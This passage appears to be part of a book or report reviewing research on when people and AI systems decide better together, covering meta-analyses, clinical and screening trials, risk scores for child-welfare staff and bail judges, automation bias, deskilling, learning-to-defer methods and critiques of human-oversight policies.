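*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early review. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 results. To combine different measures of performance, they divided each difference by its standard deviation to get a number called Hedges' g.

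| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
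| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

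The last two rows matter more for the argument about experts. One of the experiments used the same interface and the same quality of AI for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. By the formula above, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes.

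A supporter of decision support could fairly object to some of this. Choosing the better of the two after seeing the results favours whichever was lucky, so the comparison is slightly harsh when they are close. An experiment that shows the person and the model the same photograph also gives the person no chance to use a fact the model lacks, such as a broken leg. The loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

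Later studies don't continue that trend. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for experiments and extract the results, and the agents will keep adding new ones. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and includes only generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

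The combination did better in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task. This is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, two reviews with different methods and mostly different studies agree on the main result.

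Reviews limited to medicine report similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, report that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' review of 52 healthcare studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

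### Doctors with a language model

In the newest randomised study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients who answered questions aloud. In about half of them, an assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They weren't allowed to look anything up, so the study doesn't show how the assistant compares with a textbook or a search engine. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

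A trial in Kenya was a harder test because it involved real patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during the consultation. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated effect of the model was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

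The officers with the model did write better notes, and a panel of experts was more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and considered its advice definitely or mostly safe in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of the cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Good advice may do little for patients if the person receiving it can't tell when to follow it.

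Three other randomised trials also measured the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complicated written cases. Those in the AI group gave an answer, saw a suggestion from OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, and could then change their answer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors used a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Some consulted it before forming a view and others afterwards. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which gave half of its 50 doctors access to a language model alongside their usual resources.

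| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (model first) or 82% (doctor first) | 87% (90% in the abstract) |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so only the figures within a row are comparable. The model alone scored highest in all three trials, so none shows doctors improving on it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, though, its lead over the doctors who used it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. That trial had the most carefully designed way for doctors and the model to work together, which suggests that design can close much of the gap.

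In the kidney trial, doctors lost accuracy mainly by failing to use GPT-5's correct answers. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctors switched to a correct answer in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion, although GPT-5 had probably agreed with many of the 69, so those doctors had no bad suggestion to reject. Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group scored only 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. They may have made less effort because they knew that help was coming. If so, comparing the same doctors before and after they see advice exaggerates its value.

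Working from written cases probably helped these models, as it did MYCIN. Newer models have since replaced them. A more accurate model would probably help doctors more, but it would leave them fewer of its mistakes to correct.

### Mammograms and Microsoft's diagnostic system

The best evidence from routine care comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women. In the AI group, the software sorted scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in this group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

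Some cancers appear between one screening and the next, often because the first screening missed them. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be chance. This result met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no worse on this measure.

This is strong evidence for using AI to support radiologists. But no group of women had their scans read by the software alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the software's performance. Besides offering an opinion, the software also determined how much attention the radiologists gave each scan.

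Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against doctors instead of giving it to them. The system works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

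The study compares the system with doctors working without it. By the earlier formula, a doctor supervising a system with 83% accuracy would have to correct its mistakes at about five times the rate at which she spoiled its correct answers to improve on it. The general physicians in the study would probably find that difficult, because they were much less accurate than the system, like the people judging hotel reviews. Specialists might do better. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

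### Call screeners and judges

Public officials often know things that a risk score leaves out, and scoring errors in Pennsylvania let researchers test whether officials use that knowledge. In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing staff at its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each call. A model calculated the scores from public records, predicting whether the authorities would remove a child from home or receive another report. For the riskiest calls, the system displayed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model incorrect data, often zeros, which made some of the scores wrong.

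De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did. The staff investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second, so the staff's suspicions seem to have been justified.

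The staff clearly weren't following the score blindly, and this is unusually good evidence because they were deciding about real children. But they acted on more than half of the mistaken flags, and the "correct" score was only what the same model would have produced from the right data. The study therefore shows that people can protect a decision from a faulty system, but not whether they improve on one that works properly.

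Judges who override risk scores have a worse record on average. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research in which giving judges risk scores reduced jailing less than reformers had hoped, or not at all, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the scores. In Kentucky, judges more often overrode a low or moderate score when the defendant was black. In Maryland, where some sentencing recommendations contained human errors, judges tended to accept those that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

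*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether bail judges' overrides improved on the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

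This result implies that letting every judge override the model would make decisions less accurate, while forbidding overrides would waste the knowledge of the best judges. To let only the best judges override, a court would first have to identify them.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

People can fail to correct a system because they trust it too much. In automation bias, a person either misses a problem because the system didn't flag it or acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias worse, and holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it.

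The Spanish study measured the second form by having its assistant also produce diagnoses during consultations in which doctors couldn't see them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time without seeing it and 55.8% of the time when they could see it. The difference could be chance. Doctors matched many wrong suggestions they hadn't seen, so agreement with a wrong suggestion often means only that the doctor and the assistant made similar mistakes.

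People may be more likely to accept advice that comes with sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the response of a language model called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no separate control group, so some of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

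The published counts also make it possible to work out how the doctors would have done by copying CORA:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have gained another five percentage points by accepting all its answers. They avoided 34% of its mistakes but missed 10% of its correct answers. The first rate was about three times the second, but at this level of accuracy it had to be more than seven times the second for the doctors to improve on CORA's answers.

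Doctors were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a source supported it, whether or not the answer was right. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, she switched to its answer in 77% of cases if she thought a source supported it and in 34% if she didn't. When she was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last two results come from few cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Even so, it would be risky for a hospital to assume that doctors will catch mistakes because they can check the sources.

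Trusting a system too little is just as common in these studies. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, yet on average they did no better with its help, because they gave its opinion too little weight. The kidney specialists made a similar mistake when they ignored GPT-5 in about half of the cases where it could have corrected them. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI would help them reject bad advice, but they would also reject more good advice. They need to get better at telling the two apart, which is much harder to teach.

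### Losing the skill

A person who is good at catching a system's mistakes today may not stay good at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for, but a drop of about this size would worry a hospital if its software failed.

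Beginners may have a different problem, because they can come to depend on a system before they learn the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students who had none, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

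Neither study followed people who had supervised a system for years, and the pooled experiments were too short to show whether skills last. The Allegheny County staff had all learned to screen calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that this helped them notice the mistakes, and ask whether staff hired afterwards would do as well. If not, a trial in a system's first year will overestimate how well people catch its mistakes years later.

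### When the person helps

A person helps most by adding information the model doesn't have. The hotline staff could listen to the caller and look up the correct records, and the best bail judges seem to have used facts the algorithm didn't have. A doctor who reads the same typed summary as the model can improve its decisions only by reasoning better than it does.

She can also help if she makes different mistakes from the model. Suppose two doctors and a model are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right 80% of the time and the extra opinions are useless. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems did better than either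 alone, because their errors differed. This is the strongest result in favor of combining people and models. But the study pooled separate opinions, and a doctor with the final say may discard the better opinion.

Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer without showing it her own. It is less clear whether she should also answer before seeing the model's. Doctors who consulted the model first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second, although their overall scores did not differ significantly.

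People also need feedback to learn which of their overrides are worthwhile, and judges and doctors often don't get it. An organisation could record every override, follow up the cases where it can, and count how often each person corrects a wrong answer and how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one. Without that count, everyone could easily conclude from memorable successes that the overrides help. Memorable failures can also mislead, because people tend to abandon an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

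Checking advice takes time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the hotline staff had time to examine the original records. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which using GPT-4 improved 92 doctors' decisions about managing patients by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. In the Kenyan trial, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the model, so the officers had little time to think about an alert.

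Finally, the person needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong. In the chest X-ray study, the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and its uncertain advice made radiologists perform worse. Displaying a confidence level isn't enough by itself, and it made no significant difference across the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. The signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and people have to respond to it. CORA's sources partly separated them. When most of the doctors who checked the sources saw support for CORA's answer, it was right on 93% of questions, compared with 66% when they didn't. But the sources gave no warning when a wrong answer looked well supported. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the X-ray study, suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its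 assessment only when they were unsure.

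## Dividing the cases between person and model

Rajpurkar's suggestion for chest X-rays is a form of deferral, in which a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. The person can't change the system's answers on the cases it keeps. This prevents her from overriding correct answers, as people often do when they are free to, but also from correcting mistakes, so the results depend heavily on which cases reach her.

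### When to pass a case on

The system should pass a case on when

model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of the person's time

If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is simply the probability of a mistake. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine and 200 are unusual. With invented numbers, the model is better at the routine cases and the doctor at the unusual ones:

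| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 720 (90%) | 120 (60%) | 840 |
| Doctor alone | 680 (85%) | 160 (80%) | 840 |
| Model takes routine cases, doctor takes unusual ones | 720 | 160 | 880 |

The perfect split gets 40 more cases right than either could alone, and the doctor has to decide only a fifth of them.

If the system instead passes the doctor 200 cases at random, about 160 will be routine and 40 unusual. The doctor gets eight fewer of the routine cases right than the model would, and eight more of the unusual ones, so the total is 840 again. The whole gain therefore depends on recognising the unusual cases. A system that recognised them imperfectly, and passed on 120 unusual cases and 80 routine ones, would get 860 right.

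Passing an unusual case to the doctor prevents 0.2 mistakes on average, but it also takes her time. If the hospital values her time on each case at 0.1 mistakes, the system should pass on the unusual cases, but at 0.25 it should keep every case.

Deferral depends on modelling experts, although it looks like a compromise between modelling and assisting them. The rule needs an estimate of how often the doctor would be wrong on a given kind of case, and that estimate is a model of her judgement. It is less demanding than a full judgement model because it only has to predict whether she will be right, not what she will say. But building it requires the correct answers to her past cases, which Goldberg's method did not need.

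The rule is also limited to the model's cues. It therefore classes a broken-leg case, in which the decisive fact is not among those cues, as routine and leaves it to the model, so the doctor who would have noticed that fact never sees the patient.

### Learning where the expert goes wrong

Since the 1950s, researchers have built models that decline to answer when they are unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this approach ignores who gets the case next. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, the model should answer even when it is unsure. They called their alternative "learning to defer" because the system learns from the decision-maker's record as well as its own.

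They tested it on the records of American defendants, predicting who would reoffend. The decision-maker was a second model, which they made unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions about younger defendants. It was then less accurate overall than the first model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either. The system had learned to pass more of the older defendants to the decision-maker. However, the simulated decision-maker was also given information about which defendants would go on to commit a violent offence, which no judge could have.

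Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. They treated "pass it to the expert" as one more possible answer. During training, the system gets credit for the correct answer, and also for passing the case on if the expert got it right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this produces the deferral rule above, with no penalty for time. Learning to answer and to defer together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases the expert finds difficult.

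In one of their tests, the task was to name the object in a photograph, and the expert was a simulated average person based on real people's answers. They had human answers for only 5,000 photographs, so they trained a model to predict people's mistakes on the other 50,000. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and passed about half of the photographs to the simulated person.

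Combining a model with a fair expert can still produce an unfair system. In another test, on detecting abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the model and 0.03 for the simulated expert. When the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the gap rose to 0.45.

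### When the expert changes

These methods assume that the expert is equally good all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the doctor in the example got worse by the same 11 percentage points on unusual cases, passing her one would prevent only 0.09 mistakes on average. If her time on each case is valued at 0.1 mistakes, the system should stop passing her unusual cases until she has rested.

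Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and updates its estimate from her recent results. On photographs, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator who tired most, and by less than one percentage point for a steadier one. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers. Their test on chest X-rays is weaker evidence because they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also models a person's errors as fatigue builds.

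A system that rarely passes cases to the expert can't detect that she has recovered, as Mou and colleagues acknowledge. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the system learns the correct answer only for cases it passes on, and only after the expert has worked through her queue. A hospital could address both problems by also passing on some cases at random. In the example, passing on 40 random routine cases would mean two fewer correct answers on average, and the doctor would see a sample of the cases the system normally keeps. But the hospital would then have an hourly record of her mistakes, and Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such a record to monitor her.

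Passing a case to an expert can also change how the expert decides it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. On conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its prediction. Replacing the wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then left conditions that needed treatment untreated significantly more often than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

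The effect can also help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people looked for animals in photographs from the Serengeti. They were more accurate when they knew that the AI had passed a photograph on but didn't know what it had predicted. Either way, the 80% in the hospital example might not hold once the doctor knows why she is getting the case.

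The hospital therefore has to measure whether passing cases to the doctor helped. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. If the hospital also records what the model would have answered on those cases, it can compare the model's answers directly with the doctor's. If it doesn't, it can compare cases that only just qualified for the doctor with cases that only just missed. That comparison is fair, but it applies only to borderline cases and not to very unusual ones.

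### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Even the best rule for dividing cases between a model and an expert is of limited use when each has only half of the information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model might get the first fact from a patient's vital signs, while the doctor learns the second by talking to the patient. Each can rule out two answers but has to guess between the others, so each is right half the time. No rule for passing cases to the doctor can do better than 50%, because the vital signs don't show when her guess is right. If the doctor gives the model the second fact, its answer is always right.

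They propose that the system ask her for such facts when they would most reduce its expected loss, with a limit on how often it can interrupt her. This uses her knowledge better than deferral does, but it makes her an informant again, as MYCIN did. She sees the patient and answers the system's questions, but no longer makes the decision herself.

### Choosing what to hand over

A person who uses an AI agent to book flights or shop usually chooses which cases to hand over, and doesn't review what the agent does with them. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* how to design such an agent, which they call a delegate, when the person can't tell some cases apart.

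Their numerical example can describe a shopping agent. The shopper knows which of four kinds of purchase she is making, and the agent knows which of four states the market is in. Each number in the first four rows is the highest price worth paying, and all 16 combinations are equally likely.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
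| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| *Delegate designed for all purchases* | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| *Delegate designed for A, B and D* | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared difference between the price chosen and the right price. The shopper can price purchase C perfectly, since the right price is always 40. For the others, her best offer is the average, 12, which gives a loss of 272.

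The obvious delegate offers the average of each column. Its loss is 70 each on A and D and 78 on B, so she hands those three purchases over and keeps C. The average loss for her and the delegate together is 54.5. Including C in the averages raises the delegate's prices, even though she never hands C over. A delegate that averages only the other three rows cuts the average joint loss to 5.3.

If each delegate handled every purchase alone, the second would have the higher average loss, 268 against 202. A company that picks the model with the best overall test score could therefore pick the one that does worse when it shares the cases with a person.

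With many kinds of case, finding the best set for the delegate to specialise in is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large problem of this type quickly. The problem is manageable in some situations, such as when the person or the delegate has only a few facts that the other lacks. A company could also release a delegate, see what people use it for, redesign it for those uses and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process can settle on a design that isn't the best, although in their simulations with many features the result was close to the best.

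The result assumes that the shopper knows how well the delegate does on average for each kind of purchase. She sees the kind of purchase she is handing over, but not the market or the delegate's choice, so she would have to learn this from how purchases turn out. That could be very difficult for a medical decision whose results take years to appear.

### Giving people the morally weighty cases

The deferral rule depends on counting mistakes, which is impossible in a case with no correct answer, like that of the robber and the clerk. Another way to divide the work is to leave such cases to people and give the rest to the system.

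van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried this with seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, and each had to go to intensive care, to a ward or home. When two patients had equal claims to the last bed, the system gave both to the professional. It decided the others itself, but she could take over any of them.

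The professionals liked being able to take over cases, and several thought the approach had potential. But five found it hard to keep an overview. The system's ordinary decisions filled beds, which changed the choices left to them, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Five also missed the survival statistics that an earlier, advice-only version had shown them for each patient. They felt slightly less responsible for patients than they had with that version.

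The division also left the system to make some decisions that most people would call morally weighty. The system scored patients 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms, and sent anyone with at least 2.5 to intensive care. It then added or subtracted up to 0.25 for each of age, profession, gender and family situation, according to priorities the professional had stated beforehand. A severely ill patient who lost 0.25 on three of these would score 2.25 and go to a ward, while one with average symptoms who gained 0.25 on two would score 2.5 and go to intensive care. Neither case needed to reach the professional, because there was no tie. Professionals could have found such decisions by reading the system's explanations, but they rarely had time.

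A system that treats a case as a moral choice only when two patients tie will handle many other moral choices as routine. The professional still sees the ties, but she no longer sees how her stated priorities affect everyone else, or the earlier decisions that left only one bed.

### Checking experts against their own practice

The expert can also make every decision herself, with a judgement model as a check. After she decides, the model predicts what she would usually do, and the system alerts her only if her decision differs from the prediction. Madras and colleagues mention auditing a decision-maker as one use for a model that works alongside her.

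The alerts flag her departures from her usual practice, which Goldberg's models left out and which can come from carelessness or from knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose she makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and 100 of them are departures. In 60 she was careless and got the answer wrong, and in 40 she had noticed something that made the unusual answer right. Replacing her with the model would correct the 60 but make the 40 wrong, a net gain of 20 correct decisions. If she reviews the alerts and can tell the two kinds apart, she gains all 60. If she follows every alert, she gains only 20, the same as if the model had replaced her.

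Van der Waa and colleagues' study suggests a real risk that experts will give in to the system. In the version that only gave advice, many of the professionals changed their decision when the advice differed from it. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. An expert might find an alert based on her own record even harder to dismiss, or easier to judge because she knows her own reasons.

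With this use of a model, the expert still sees every case and forms her own view before the computer responds. But the model has also learned the mistakes she makes consistently, like the false exclusions that some fingerprint examiners repeated, so it doesn't warn her about them. She could take the absence of an alert as confirmation that she was right, when it means only that she decided as usual. The model also needs updating when good practice changes. If a new guideline recommended that surgeons operate less often, an old model would raise an alert each time a surgeon followed it.

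## What each design does to oversight and accountability

Suppose a surgeon decides against an operation, then changes her mind after seeing an alert that she would usually operate in such a case. If the patient dies in surgery, his family will want to know who made the decision and why. The answer would be different if the hospital had let a judgement model decide alone, or had used a deferral rule to assign each case to either the model or the surgeon.

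| | A person decides, with support | A judgement model decides | A deferral rule splits the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a decision | The person, before it takes effect | Whoever can switch the model off, often for every case at once | The person, but only in the cases that reach her |
| Who can inspect its grounds | Anyone can ask her, but she may not know all her reasons | Anyone with access can rerun the case with one fact changed | As for the other two, but someone must also inspect the rule |
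| Whether anyone can test it before use | Only in a trial with real users, on fairly few cases | Yes, on thousands of cases | Yes for the model, but the rule also depends on how the person performs |
| Who answers for harm | Usually the person | Unclear: the hospital, the developer or the expert it copies | Depends on who got the case |
| How it copes with volume | Each case gets less time | Easily, but it repeats its mistakes | Well, until too many cases reach the person |

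### Testing a model and questioning a person

A hospital can test a judgement model on thousands of cases before any patient depends on it. If the model makes no serious mistake in n cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about

3 / n

When a test of n cases turns up no serious mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious mistakes, p, is found by solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. For a model tested on 3,000 cases, the limit is 0.1%. A surgeon might agree to answer 100 test cases, which would give a limit of 3% if she made no serious mistakes. In a department with 40,000 patients a year, these limits allow up to 40 serious mistakes by the model and up to 1,200 by the surgeon. The hospital can also keep using one version of the model, so that it is the same next year as on the day of the test, while the surgeon may be more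 tired or more skilled by then.

The calculation holds only for patients like those in the test, and it requires correct answers to compare the results with. In the case of the armed robber and the shop clerk, a test of 3,000 scenarios would show what the model does but not whether it should do that.

Testers can also rerun one case with a single fact changed. If the model takes the robber to hospital when he is 20 but leaves him when he is 50, his age made the difference, whatever explanation the model prints. Nobody can do this reliably with the surgeon, because she would probably recognise the case the second time. She can give her reasons, but they may be incomplete or she may have thought of them afterwards. But the patient's family would need access to the model to run such a test, and a developer may deny them access to protect a trade secret.

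A person is better than a model at responding to an individual case. A patient can tell the surgeon that his medical records are wrong, or that he would rather live with the pain, and she can change the decision immediately. A model can take such an objection into account only if its designers provided a way to enter it.

### Choices made before the first case

Someone has to choose whose answers a judgement model will copy and which facts it will use. In DARPA's In the Moment programme, for example, researchers chose the attributes on which one medic's algorithm could differ from another's. In a hospital, an engineer might decide whether the model uses a patient's age without anyone in charge knowing.

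Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that public bodies often leave choices like these to developers. The choices can matter a great deal. When the pandemic cancelled England's school exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that schools proposed. The algorithm lowered 39% of them based on each school's past results, but left the grades of small classes alone. Small classes are much more common in fee-paying schools, so this exemption helped richer families, whether or not anyone intended it to.

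Ofqual's grading algorithm could be used to argue for or against models. One design choice affected students across the country, but this also made the pattern easy to see, and a public outcry forced the government to abandon the adjusted grades. If thousands of teachers had each slightly favoured richer pupils, the bias would have been far harder to prove and reverse.

Some mistakes are visible only in the totals. In 2014 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, told a testing company to look for cheating in the English tests taken for student visas. The company's voice-recognition software flagged 97% of 58,000 results, a rate Butler calls implausibly high, and the Home Office relied on these findings to withdraw thousands of visas. An official reading one student's file could not have seen that rate, so requiring a person to review every file would not have revealed the problem, but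 checking the overall rate should have.

Butler points out that a minister can't review thousands of daily decisions but could make the few design choices that shape them. This is a good argument for modelling, provided that someone accountable makes those choices. British administrative law does little to ensure this. The courts restrict how far officials may delegate their powers, but they focus on who makes the final decision. An official who signs off each case can satisfy the courts even if a private developer has already decided what counts as high risk.

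### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Most governments that regulate these systems want a person involved in each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other official documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without precisely defining the term.

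Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Most of the experiments on how people use advice support this. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

He also objects that the policies make flawed systems acceptable. When people worry that an agency's system makes mistakes, the agency assures them that an official has the final say. The agency can then keep the system without fixing it, and when it fails, the official gets the blame.

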